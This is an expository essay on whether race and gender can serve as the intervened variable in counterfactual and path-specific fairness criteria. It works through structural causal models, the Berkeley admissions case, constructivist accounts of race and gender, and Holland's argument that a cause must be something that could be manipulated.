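# Whether race and gender can serve as causal variables in counterfactual and path-specific fairness definitions

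## Causal models and the social construction of race and gender

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness are criteria for deciding whether an automated prediction discriminates. To apply one, an analyst takes a person the system has scored, changes that person's race or gender (the *protected attribute*, written A) in a mathematical model of causes and effects, and compares the scores before and after. Machine-learning researchers published a series of these criteria from 2017 on, hoping that a model of how the data came about would settle disputes that comparisons of group statistics had not. Some philosophers and legal scholars reply that this approach misunderstands race and gender. They argue that social facts are part of what these categories are, and that no variable exists that an analyst could change in the way the criteria require.

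Suppose a lender's scoring model rejects a Black mortgage applicant, and she asks whether she would have been approved had she been white. The model uses her income and neighbourhood but not her race, so if the analyst changes only the race entry in her file, her score stays the same and she still gets no loan. But had she been white, she might well have grown up in a different neighbourhood, with parents who owned a house there. If the analyst changes her neighbourhood too, she may get the loan. The answer depends on what the analyst lets change along with race, which a causal model specifies.

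American law uses a test close to the applicant's question. In 2020 the US Supreme Court described its test for sex discrimination in employment as changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage as an example of the causal idea of discrimination. Applying the test to race requires first specifying what is being changed.

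### Diagrams, equations and interventions

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. In the lender's case, one arrow might run from race to neighbourhood and another from neighbourhood to the decision. Neighbourhood is then a *mediator*, a variable on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. A causal path is an unbroken series of arrows that all point the same way.

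Behind the diagram stands a *structural causal model*. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, define one by four ingredients: background factors U that the model leaves unexplained, variables V that it does explain, one equation for each variable in V, and a probability distribution over U. Each equation gives a variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of the background factors that bear on it. For the lender, with N for neighbourhood, I for income and Y for the decision, the equations could be:

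- N = f(A, U_N)
- I = h(A, U_I)
- Y = g(N, I)

An *intervention*, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for A with the fixed value a and leaves every other equation unchanged. The new value then propagates through the equations for N, I and Y. This differs from selecting people who already have that value. Filtering the lender's files for a rich neighbourhood picks out people with high incomes, but setting one applicant's neighbourhood to a rich one does not change her income, because N does not appear in the equation for I.

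A does not appear in the equation for Y either, so race has no *direct effect* on this lender's decisions. Any effect it has is *indirect*, through N and I. That is why changing the applicant's entry for race while holding everything else fixed did not change the lender's decision.

### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard teaching example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women campus-wide. Within departments the gap disappears, and in some, women did slightly better than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which together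 drew over a third of all applicants.

| Department | Women applying | Men applying | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30% | 45% |

Just over half of these men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did.

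Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models, represents the admissions case with three variables: gender, department choice and admission. Arrows run from gender to both department choice and admission, and from department choice to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that Pearl identifies the direct effect of gender on admission with intentional discrimination. The indirect effect, through the mediator of department choice, obscures the direct effect in the raw totals.

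Pearl's framework offers more than one way to measure a direct effect. The *controlled direct effect* fixes the mediator at a chosen value for everyone. For department C, this means sending every applicant there and comparing the admission rate when all of them count as men with the rate when all of them count as women. If no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of department and the decision, these are the rates in the table, 37% for men and 34% for women. For department A the rates are 62% and 82%, so each department has its own controlled direct effect, and there need not be a single figure for the university.

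The *natural direct effect* leaves applicants in the departments they would have chosen anyway and changes only the gender that bears directly on the decision. Write Y(a, D(a′)) for the decision on an applicant whose gender is a as far as the committee is concerned, and whose department is the one the applicant would have chosen with gender a′. Taking women as the starting point and E for the average over applicants:

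- natural direct effect = E[Y(man, D(woman))] − E[Y(woman, D(woman))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(woman, D(man))] − E[Y(woman, D(woman))]

Under the same assumption about unrecorded factors, the natural direct and indirect effects can be calculated from the table. If women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the men's rates, 30.3% would have been admitted, which matches their actual rate to one decimal place. The natural direct effect is therefore about zero. If women had kept their own admission rates in each department but applied to departments in the same proportions as men, 51.5% would have been admitted, so the natural indirect effect is about 21 percentage points. The two effects do not add up to the total gap of 14 points because women did much better than men in department A, and that advantage has a larger effect when women apply there as often as men did.

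On Pearl's reading, these figures show little sign of intentional discrimination against women. But that reading assumes that the women and men who chose a given department were equally strong candidates. Pearl's textbook has a fuller diagram that adds the applicant's career objectives and an unrecorded variable for aptitude. If the women who chose a department were stronger candidates than the men who chose it, equal admission rates would hide unequal treatment. The calculation also does not show that the path through department choice is free of discrimination. Women may have preferred other subjects to engineering, or they may have avoided it because they knew that engineering departments treated women badly, and the three-variable diagram is consistent with both explanations.

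### What the gender variable stands for

An arrow from "gender" to department choice makes sense only if the variable stands for something that can shape a young person's interests. Upbringing, encouragement and other people's expectations plausibly can, and these come with being seen and raised as a girl. The ticked box in the university's records cannot, and chromosomes are hardly a better explanation of why somebody picks history over physics. For the arrow from "gender" to the committee's decision, the variable must instead stand for whatever the committee read off the application.

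Writers who distinguish the two terms use *sex* for bodily features such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, and *gender* for the social meanings and practices that surround those features. Everyday English does not make this distinction. The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000) remarks in *Gender and Race* that outside a narrow part of the academic world, "gender" has become the polite way to talk about the sexes. Many causal diagrams also fail to separate the terms, since the data set has one column for sex or gender and the modeller draws one variable per column. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann relabel Pearl's "Gender" variable "Sex" because they read his diagram as treating it as a physical trait that then produces social results. Some philosophers would not treat even sex as purely bodily. Mossé and colleagues note the appeal of the view that social facts partly make up both sex and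 gender, given that societies differ in how they classify intersex people.

A variable called "race" can likewise refer to an entry on a form, skin colour, ancestry or a person's whole position in society.

### Two kinds of social construction

Most parties to this debate agree that race and gender are socially constructed. Mossé and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ron Mallon, distinguish two meanings of this claim. A category is *causally* constructed when the way people classify its members shapes what the members are like. For example, if a school puts some pupils in a bottom set and then teaches them less, they will come to know less. A category is *constitutively* constructed when social facts, as a matter of convention, largely make up membership in it. Being a landlord, for example, consists in standing in a certain legal relation to a tenant, and that relation does not cause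 some further condition of being a landlord.

Timing helps distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones, because a cause comes before its effect while a constitutive relation holds all at once. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of August, which falls in summer in the northern hemisphere because of what the two words mean, not because August causes summer.

Haslanger's definition of *woman* is the best-known constitutive account of gender. A person is a woman, on this definition, if and only if she is systematically subordinate along some dimension (economic, political, legal, social and so on) and certain bodily features mark her as a target for that treatment. The features may be real or imagined; what matters is that people take them as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. A longer version has three conditions:

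1. People regularly observe or imagine such features in her.
2. Within her society's dominant ideology, the features mark her as someone who ought to occupy positions that are in fact subordinate.
3. Her meeting the first two conditions plays a role in her actual subordination.

The third condition introduces causal construction, but the subordination itself is part of what it is to be a woman. Haslanger therefore accepts that someone without a female body could be a woman, that a female whom nobody subordinated would not be one, and that feminism should hope for a day when there are no more women, though not for a day without females.

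Her account of race has the same structure. A group is racialized when its members hold a subordinate or privileged position and are marked for that position by bodily features that people take as signs of ancestry in a particular region. Membership in a racialized group therefore varies with the setting. Her examples include the Irish and the Italians, whom Americans once racialized but no longer do.

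Haslanger offers these definitions as proposals. She says that her priority is to revise what we mean by the words for theoretical and political purposes, and she does not claim that ordinary talk of race and gender was about these social positions all along. Anyone who uses her definitions to object to a causal diagram therefore needs a further reason to think that the categories she describes are the ones relevant to discrimination.

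### Thin and thick accounts of race

Constructivists about race disagree over how much of a person's social situation is part of her race. *Thin* constructivists hold that appearance and ancestry determine a person's race, and that society then attaches consequences to the classification. On this view, race is only causally constructed. *Thick* constructivists hold that membership in a race consists partly of social facts. Haslanger's account is thick because social standing is one of its conditions for membership.

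Mossé and colleagues collect several other versions. The philosopher Paul Taylor includes appearance, ancestry and a person's place in the social conditions statistically associated with them, such as employment, insurance and housing. Charles Mills lists seven criteria by which people identify themselves and others racially: bodily appearance, ancestry, the person's awareness of that ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. The legal scholar Ian Haney-López describes race in terms of chance (looks and descent), context (the surrounding society) and choice (the decisions of daily life).

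One objection to thick accounts is that, if housing and education are part of race, a white student could seemingly change race by enrolling at a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues reply that a feature can be part of the basis of a category without being enough by itself to move anyone in or out of it. They add that thin accounts also have trouble with people who pass as members of another race and people whose classification changes when they travel. These cases count against the thinnest accounts, but it is less clear that they support including housing or insurance in the definition of race, since a person can pass because of her appearance and what others believe about her descent.

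### Where the two ideas collide

The fairness criteria ask an analyst to set A to a new value and follow the consequences through the mediators. This requires race, neighbourhood, income and schooling to be separate variables, each with its own equation. Causal modellers call this assumption modularity. A thin constructivist can accept it. The lender's applicant had her appearance and ancestry before she had a neighbourhood, and where she grew up depended partly on how people responded to those traits. An arrow from race to neighbourhood describes that sequence well enough, and one can at least ask what would have happened to a person of different ancestry.

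On a thick account of race such as Taylor's, an applicant's race consists partly in her housing conditions. This is a problem only when a causal diagram contains both race and the facts that make it up, but fairness diagrams usually do, because those facts are the mediators the fairness criteria were written to handle. Making the applicant white while keeping her neighbourhood fixed then changes some parts of her race but not another, and it is hard to say what race the resulting person has. Letting the neighbourhood change does not solve the problem, because the arrow from race to neighbourhood would still connect a whole to one of its parts.

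## How counterfactual and path-specific fairness use the protected attribute

The mortgage applicant asked what the lender would have decided had she been white. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned questions like hers into a test for predictors. Write X for everything a system records about a person apart from A, U for the background factors in the causal model, and Ŷ for the system's prediction. Ŷ(a) is the prediction a person would receive after the intervention do(A = a). A predictor is *counterfactually fair* if, for all records x and a, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take:

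P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person get the same prediction in the actual world and in the modelled world where her protected attribute differs. The definition conditions on her actual records in both cases, so it compares two versions of one person, not her and someone from another group. It uses probabilities because her records may not be enough to infer her background factors exactly.

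The left side is simply what the system predicts for her now. Computing the right side takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from Pearl:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background factors U from the person's actual records.
2. *Action*: replace the equation for A with the new value a′.
3. *Prediction*: recompute every variable downstream of A, using the inferred U.

### A worked example

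Suppose a university predicts applicants' first-year marks from an entrance test score T. Each applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1, and the university's analysts work with two equations:

- T = 70 − 10A + U
- Ŷ = 0.5T − 4A

The first equation is a hypothesis that belonging to group 1 lowers a person's score by 10 points. In it, U covers everything else that affects the score and averages zero in each group. The second equation is the university's own formula, which it knows exactly.

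An applicant from group 1 has a score of 65, so the formula predicts a mark of 28.5. The abduction step solves 65 = 70 − 10 + U, which gives U = 5. Setting A to 0 while keeping U at 5 raises her test score to 75 and her predicted mark to 37.5.

The two predictions differ by 9 points. Of these, 4 are the direct effect, because the formula subtracts 4 points from everyone in group 1. The other 5 are the effect through T, because group membership lowered her test score by 10 points and the formula multiplies that score by 0.5.

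### Which predictors pass

The obvious repair is to delete A from the formula and predict 0.5T. That removes the direct effect, but the applicant still gets 32.5 as she is and 37.5 with A changed. To pass, the formula has to use A to give back what the test took away:

Ŷ = 0.5T + 5A

This predictor gives her 37.5 in both worlds because substituting the equation for T turns it into 35 + 0.5U, which does not contain A. More generally, Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not affect. They also describe a car insurer whose customers of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars, so car colour helps to predict accidents. In a linear model, predicting accidents from car colour alone is unfair to that race, but adding race as a predictor makes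 the prediction fair.

Two applicants who both score 65 now receive different predictions, 37.5 in group 1 and 32.5 in group 0, because the first has U = 5 and the second U = −5. The definition permits this, odd as it may look, because neither applicant is the counterfactual version of the other. Silva (2024), a co-author of the original definition, uses the same reasoning in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* to answer critics who feared that the criterion would treat an exceptional applicant with a disability as merely average. If the disability can only lower scores, he replies, then of two applicants with equal scores, the one with the disability should get a prediction at least as high as the other's.

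Predictors that pass the test are usually somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues used survey records of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year marks. They judged that race and sex affect both entrance test scores and college grades, so a fair predictor could not use any of the recorded variables directly. One of their fair predictors therefore used residuals, the parts of each student's score and grades left over after a regression on race and sex, which correspond to U in the example. Its root-mean-square error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The researchers tested these two ordinary predictors for unfairness by assuming that their own causal model was true, so the exercise is more an illustration of the method than evidence about law schools.

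A perfectly accurate predictor can still fail counterfactual fairness. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and default on loans, then race affects default, and a perfect forecast of default changes when race changes. Kusner and colleagues consider this an advantage of the definition because it keeps historical injustice out of the decision. Silva concedes that a borrower who gets the loan still faces the higher risk, but replies that public funds or tax incentives could spread the cost of defaults.

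### What the data cannot settle

Some later work uses "counterfactual fairness" for a weaker condition. *SPARC* (2024), a paper on a scalable method for path-specific fairness, describes it as a total effect of zero, meaning that predictions have the same distribution across the population whichever value an intervention gives to A. Kusner and colleagues had warned against relying on this condition alone, because a system could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half and still have an average effect of zero.

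The individual version avoids this problem but needs an assumption that no experiment can check. In the example, T = 70 − 10A + U implies that the applicant would score 5 points above her group's average in either group. Suppose instead that each person has two background factors, U₁ for the score she would get in group 1 and U₀ for the score she would get in group 0. Both are normally distributed with the same spread, and their correlation is ρ. The data can't reveal ρ because nobody can observe both scores for one person. But the applicant's expected score in group 0 depends on it: 70 + 5ρ, which is 75 if ρ is 1 and 70 if ρ is 0. The supposedly fair predictor 0.5T + 5A gives her 37.5 in group 1 and an average of 35 + 2.5ρ in group 0, so it meets the individual definition only if ρ = 1.

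Silva uses a construction of this kind to refute the claim that counterfactual fairness amounts to *demographic parity*, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in each group. The predictor 0.5T + 5A satisfies demographic parity for every value of ρ. Kusner and colleagues had already called structural equations "in general unfalsifiable", and they advise treating any that survive testing as provisional conjectures.

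### Treating some paths as fair

Counterfactual fairness counts every causal path from the protected attribute A to the prediction. This is too strict for anyone who thinks a university may fairly reject more women because more of them applied to competitive departments. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) instead defines discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along disallowed paths. Which paths are disallowed depends on the domain.

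To compute a path-specific effect, the analyst gives the protected attribute A its new value along the unfair paths and its old value along all the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines path-specific fairness so that counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path counts as unfair. *PC-Fairness* (2019) also lets the analyst choose which facts about a person to condition on. Conditioning on no facts gives the average effect across the population, while conditioning on a person's full records gives the effect for that person.

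If the university declares the path through the test score fair, the analyst changes A only where the formula uses it directly and leaves the applicant's score at 65.

| Predictor | Applicant as she is | A changed on every path | A changed on the direct path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5T − 4A | 28.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.5T | 32.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.5T + 5A | 37.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |

Deleting A from the formula is enough to satisfy the path-specific criterion. The predictor that satisfied counterfactual fairness now fails, because its 5-point supplement counts as an unjustified direct effect. No linear formula that gives T any weight can satisfy both criteria, because counterfactual fairness requires the weight on A to be ten times the weight on T, and the path-specific criterion requires it to be zero.

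A fuller case from Nabi and Shpitser concerns hiring for construction work. Gender may affect the decision Y directly, through the applicant's number of children C, and through a test of physical strength S. They regard the strength test as a legitimate path for this job and the other two as illegitimate. If having children has no effect on strength, the unfair effect of changing gender from a′ to a is:

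E[Y(a, C(a), S(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

To remove such an effect, they choose how much of it to tolerate and fit the model that best matches the data within those limits. They tried this on records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial risk score called COMPAS. They treated the path from race to predicted reoffending through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. In the unconstrained model, changing race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this multiplier between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

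Their method generally achieves fairness by discarding some information about a person. It averages over the variables on the unfair paths, so if a test score is one of them, an applicant who did unusually well gets no credit for it. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018; later work cites Chiappa's 2019 version) keep those variables but correct them. They define a decision as fair to an individual if it matches the one she would have received had A been different along the unfair paths. To find that decision, they infer her background factors, set A to a baseline value on the unfair links, and recompute everything downstream.

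Adding a coursework grade, G, to the test-score example shows how this works. Let G = 10 + 0.4T − 3A + V, where V is a second background factor. The analyst regards the arrow from A to T as unfair but accepts the one from A to G, perhaps because it reflects a choice of subjects. If the applicant's grade is 35, then V = 2. The correction raises her test score from 65 to 75 and her grade from 35 to 39. This restores the 4 grade points she lost through the test score but not the 3 she lost through the accepted arrow.

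### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels individual variables, whereas the path-specific definitions label whole paths. A *resolving variable* is one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice on one reading of the Berkeley case. By the paper's sceptical standard, a predictor shows *unresolved discrimination* if any causal path runs from A to the predictor without passing through a resolving variable.

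If the test score is a resolving variable, 0.5T shows no unresolved discrimination, while both formulas that contain A show it. If no variable is resolving, even 0.5T + 5A fails. Its two paths cancel numerically, but the definition depends on whether paths exist, not on the size of their combined effect.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot in general reveal unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal models that generate the same distribution of attributes, features and outcomes. The most accurate predictor is the same in both models, but it shows unresolved discrimination in only one.

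Their other standard is more permissive and excuses every path unless it passes through a *proxy*. A proxy is a variable that A affects and that the analyst thinks should not influence the prediction, such as a person's name, visible features or the language spoken at home. With P for the proxy and R for the predictor, there is no *proxy discrimination* if, for all values p and p′:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

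Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on the proxy and leave the protected attribute A unchanged. They prefer this because they find interventions on race or gender hard to conceptualise, whereas an experimenter can change the name on an application.

Suppose an interviewer's rating is X = 50 − 5A − 6P + N, where A = 1 if the applicant belongs to group 1, P = 1 if the applicant's first name is common in that group, and N stands for everything else. A predictor equal to X shows proxy discrimination because changing the name changes the prediction by 6 points. The predictor X + 6P simplifies to 50 − 5A + N, which does not depend on the name, so it shows no proxy discrimination. Belonging to group 1 still lowers an applicant's prediction by 5 points through paths other than the name, which this definition allows.

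### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A gap between groups can also arise from something that is not an effect of A at all. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed in 2018 to split the observed gap so that this part becomes visible. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) restates their definitions and applies them to race and recidivism scores. With W for the mediators and y for the outcome of interest, the three effects of changing A from a₀ to a₁ are:

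- direct effect = P(y(a₁, W(a₀)) | a) − P(y(a₀) | a)
- indirect effect = P(y(a₀, W(a₁)) | a) − P(y(a₀) | a)
- spurious effect = P(y(a₀) | a₁) − P(y(a₀) | a₀)

The direct and indirect effects are the natural effects from the Berkeley case, calculated for people whose actual attribute is a. The spurious effect compares the two actual groups after an intervention has given everyone the same value a₀. Any remaining difference comes from factors associated with A but not caused by it.

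The test-score example shows this if U no longer averages zero in both groups. Suppose that applicants in group 1 happen to be younger, and that younger applicants do worse on the test, so that U averages −2 in group 1. The original formula then predicts 35 on average for group 0 and 25 for group 1. Of this 10-point gap, 4 points are direct, 5 are indirect and 1 is spurious. The counterfactually fair predictor, 35 + 0.5U, removes the direct and indirect points but leaves the spurious one, because changing an applicant's group in the model does not change her age.

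*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim 2022; final version 2024) builds a general template around this split. Its *Standard Fairness Model* sorts all variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators W, which the attribute may affect, and confounders Z, which it does not affect but may be associated with. In the Broward County data, Z contains age and gender, and W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The courts' system classed non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people, and the template lets an analyst ask how much of that difference is a direct effect of race, how much passes through W, and how much comes from race's association with Z.

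They link the split to two doctrines in American discrimination law. Disparate treatment, which concerns the use of race or gender in the decision itself, corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact, which concerns neutral rules that produce unequal results, also covers indirect and spurious effects, except where business necessity justifies them.

A simplified version of the Berkeley case illustrates the argument that the raw gap in admission rates is not enough to identify direct discrimination. In one model, the university admits 10% of arts applicants and 80% of science applicants regardless of gender, and 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science. In the other, the university ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Men's admission rate is 14 points higher than women's in both models, but only the second contains direct discrimination.

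More recent papers treat the template as standard. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) defines a causally fair predictor as one whose effect is zero along whichever of the three routes the analyst selects. *FairCauseSyn* (2025) applies the same diagram to synthetic data generated with the help of a large language model, with sex or race as the protected attribute and outcomes such as clinical decisions.

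The effects are still hard to measure. If an unrecorded factor influences both a mediator and the outcome, the data may not determine the direct effect. Some researchers had deleted arrows from the diagram until the calculation worked, which Nabi and Shpitser reject as "redefining success". They recommend collecting data on the missing factor or calculating bounds on the effect. Calculating bounds is the "partial identification" in the title of the 2025 paper on recidivism scores. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a survey of the limits of fairness requirements, notes that the problem grows as the measures move from whole populations towards individuals.

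### What each definition needs of the protected attribute

| Definition | What changes | What stays fixed | Boundary the analyst must draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | A, on every path | U and all other equations | Between the effects of A and everything else about the person |
| Path-specific fairness | A, on the unfair paths | U, all other equations, and A's old value on the fair paths | As above, and between fair and unfair paths |
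| No unresolved discrimination | Nothing, since only the arrows matter | The diagram | Between A and the resolving variables |
| No proxy discrimination | The proxy P | All equations except the one for P | Between A and its proxies |
| Direct, indirect and spurious effects | A, on the direct or the indirect route; for the spurious effect, the actual group | U, all other equations and A's old value on the other route; for the spurious effect, the value given to A | Between A, its mediators W and the confounders Z |

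Unlike the other definitions, path-specific fairness and the direct and indirect effects require A to have two values for the same person at once, one for the decision and another for the mediator, as in the Berkeley calculation. Nabi and Shpitser explain the idea with smoking, which they divide into nicotine and smoke. A nicotine patch supplies nicotine without smoke, so it is easy to imagine each acting alone. For race, the corresponding division would be between whatever the decision-maker responds to and whatever shaped the applicant's earlier life. Nabi and Shpitser point to experiments in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names, using the name to represent what the decision-maker responds to.

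An analyst who changes the applicant's group to 0 also assumes that T = 70 − 10A + U still determines her score and that she keeps the 5 points she earned through other factors. Plečko and Bareinboim state the general assumption that mechanisms stay the same unless someone intervenes on them. Looking for unresolved discrimination doesn't require the equations, because its definition refers only to the diagram, but removing such discrimination from a predictor does.

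Kusner and colleagues, who regard race and sex as legitimate causes, take the choice of A, the set of protected attributes, as given. They observe that if a mother's race affects her child's race and the analyst has left the mother's race out of A, a counterfactually fair predictor may use it freely. They argue that anyone who finds this absurd should add the mother's race to A. Silva stresses that the definition itself does not require the addition, since what counts as protected is a value judgement made before the calculation.

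The boundary between A and its effects can be just as unsettled. Kusner and colleagues draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood in a policing example, because housing was historically segregated. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, a variable that the protected attribute does not affect. Under the first diagram, a counterfactually fair lender would have to remove race's effect on the mortgage applicant's neighbourhood before using it, while under the second the lender could use it unadjusted.

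## Whether a cause must be something that can be manipulated

Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction that the mortgage applicant would have received if she had been white. Some statisticians hold that no such prediction exists, because nobody could have changed her race. Their slogan is "no causation without manipulation", and Paul Holland gave the argument its best-known form in 1986.

### Holland's argument

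Holland defined effects in terms of experiments. A unit, such as a patient or a pupil, can receive a treatment or go without it, and it has a *potential outcome* for each case: Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, but both must be defined for the difference to mean anything. Holland concluded that a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, even if the experiment would be unethical or impractical.

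Holland considered three explanations of why a woman did well in an exam. If her teacher coached her, one can compare her mark with the mark she would have got without coaching. If she studied, the case is less clear, because an experimenter might stop her from studying but could hardly make her study. Holland thought that her being a woman was not a cause at all. It is an attribute, he argued, and a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. In his view, saying that she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women did better in the exam than men.

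Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, criticised researchers who read the race coefficient in a regression as an effect of race. He thought race still matters to causal studies because it can interact with real causes. For example, coaching might raise marks more in one racial group than in another, but coaching would still be the cause.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument in five steps:

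1. Race is a necessary property of a person.
2. So a person of one race could not have been of another.
3. So no statement beginning "had she been white" can be true, except in the trivial sense in which some philosophers count any statement with an impossible "if" clause as true.
4. So the difference between her potential outcomes as a Black person and as a white person is undefined.
5. Every cause has such a difference defined for each person.

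It follows that race is not a cause. A critic can deny that race is necessary, deny that impossible suppositions are always trivial, or deny that every cause has a defined effect on each individual. Only the first two objections help counterfactual fairness. The third lets the critic call race a cause but leaves Ŷ(a′), the prediction the fairness test needs, undefined.

### The replies

Marcellesi argues against step 5 using one of Holland's own examples. Holland held that a pupil's achievement at primary school could not be a treatment, and so could not cause the choice of secondary school. But achievement plainly affects which schools will admit the pupil. Marcellesi infers that some causes fall outside Holland's framework. This inference seems right, but for the reason just given it does not rescue the fairness definitions.

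Marcellesi's objection to step 1 helps the fairness definitions more. Holland's only ground for calling race necessary is that race could not be a treatment in an experiment. Marcellesi replies that something can be possible even if no possible experiment could bring it about. Potential outcomes require that the person could have been otherwise, so he proposes a different slogan, "No causation without counterfactual states". This removes Holland's support for step 1, but race may still be necessary for some other reason, such as its link to ancestry.

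Marcellesi also argues that racial discrimination makes no sense unless race is a cause. He imagines a society whose only employer pays members of group A 30% less than equally qualified members of group B. The natural explanation is that a worker earns less because she is an A and the employer thinks less of As' work. Greiner and Rubin instead attribute the gap to the employer's perception of race, so their side can explain the example without accepting that race itself is a cause.

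Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the link between causes and experiments. In his framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is a cause because height and hormone levels respond to it, whether or not anyone can change a person's sex. Most of his article concerns obesity. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had objected that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality, since losing weight through diet may change the risk of death by a different amount than losing the same weight through exercise. Pearl answers that do(obesity = x) describes a minimal change to the body that leaves everything else intact, as if nature had raised the fat content of a muscle by 1%, rather than a change made through diet or exercise. He compares obesity to tyre pressure, which affects how bumpy a ride is even though people can change it only by altering the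 volume, temperature or amount of gas.

The comparison with pressure works because pressure is a definite physical quantity, whatever produced it. Pearl likewise assumes that a list of bodily factors could describe obesity. An analyst who writes do(race = white) needs a similar list for race, and constructivists disagree about what belongs on it. Pearl gives good reason to think that a cause need not be manipulable, but in this argument he does not specify the state that an applicant's schooling or income is supposed to respond to.

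Clark and Madelyn Glymour argue that race and sex are causes in a 2014 commentary, *Race and sex are causes*, which replied to a paper by the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, classes the Glymours with those who think that race is a cause in some non-manipulable way. The two sides disagreed less than the commentary's title suggests. VanderWeele and Robinson, in *Upon what to intervene?*, accept most of the commentary's points, deny ever having claimed that race and sex are not causes, and suggest that it was really aimed at Holland and Rubin. This exchange, too, left open what exactly would be different about a person of another race.

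Kusner and colleagues call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. They have a practical point, since a lender could otherwise dismiss the mortgage applicant's question as meaningless, but a question can be useful without having a single answer.

### What nobody could do in practice

Holland did not claim that causes must be things people are able to change, and hardly anyone else does, although the slogan might mean this if taken literally. The Moon's gravity causes tides even though nobody can switch it off. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, describe a study that estimated what the death rate in intensive care would have been if no patient had caught an infection in hospital, even though no known measure could prevent every infection. They report that most people in their field want a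 hypothetical change to be specific and do not mind whether it is feasible.

A strict demand for experiments would also rule out some effects of causes that can be manipulated. Path-specific fairness relies on natural direct and indirect effects, which are defined by giving one person two values of the protected attribute at once. Daniel and colleagues note that some critics reject these effects for every cause, because no randomised experiment could measure them even in principle. Someone who accepts that criticism has reason to reject path-specific fairness even if race were as easy to change as a drug. The exception is a cause that can be split into parts an experimenter could vary separately, such as the nicotine and smoke in cigarettes.

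### Which change the question means

A harder problem is that "had she been white" can describe several different changes. Daniel and colleagues consider the claim that a group of Caucasians would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. The claim doesn't specify whether they would have been Afro-Caribbean from conception, whether they would have had different genes, or who would have brought them up. Daniel and colleagues argue that the claim has a meaning only if its readers roughly agree on these details.

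Suppose the mortgage lender approves anyone who scores at least 100 points, and the applicant has 90. Changing her race when the lender decides would make no difference, because the scoring formula does not use race. If people had treated her as white from her first day at school, better teaching and job offers might have raised her income enough to add 8 points, but her score of 98 would still have been too low. If she had been born white, her parents might also have owned a house in a richer neighbourhood, adding another 12 points, and she would have got the loan with 110.

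The notation do(A = white) could refer to any of these three changes, since it specifies the variable and its new value but not when the change occurs. The timing also determines which complaint is being tested. A change at the moment of decision tests the lender's own use of race, while a change at birth also includes the effects of schools, employers and housing markets on the applicant and her parents. An analyst can specify which change she means, but she then has to defend that choice, because the fairness verdict depends on it.

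Daniel and colleagues think it would be very strange to deny that race can cause disease, but they ask for more care with claims about the size of its effect. Counterfactual fairness depends on the size of effects because it compares two predictions for one person.

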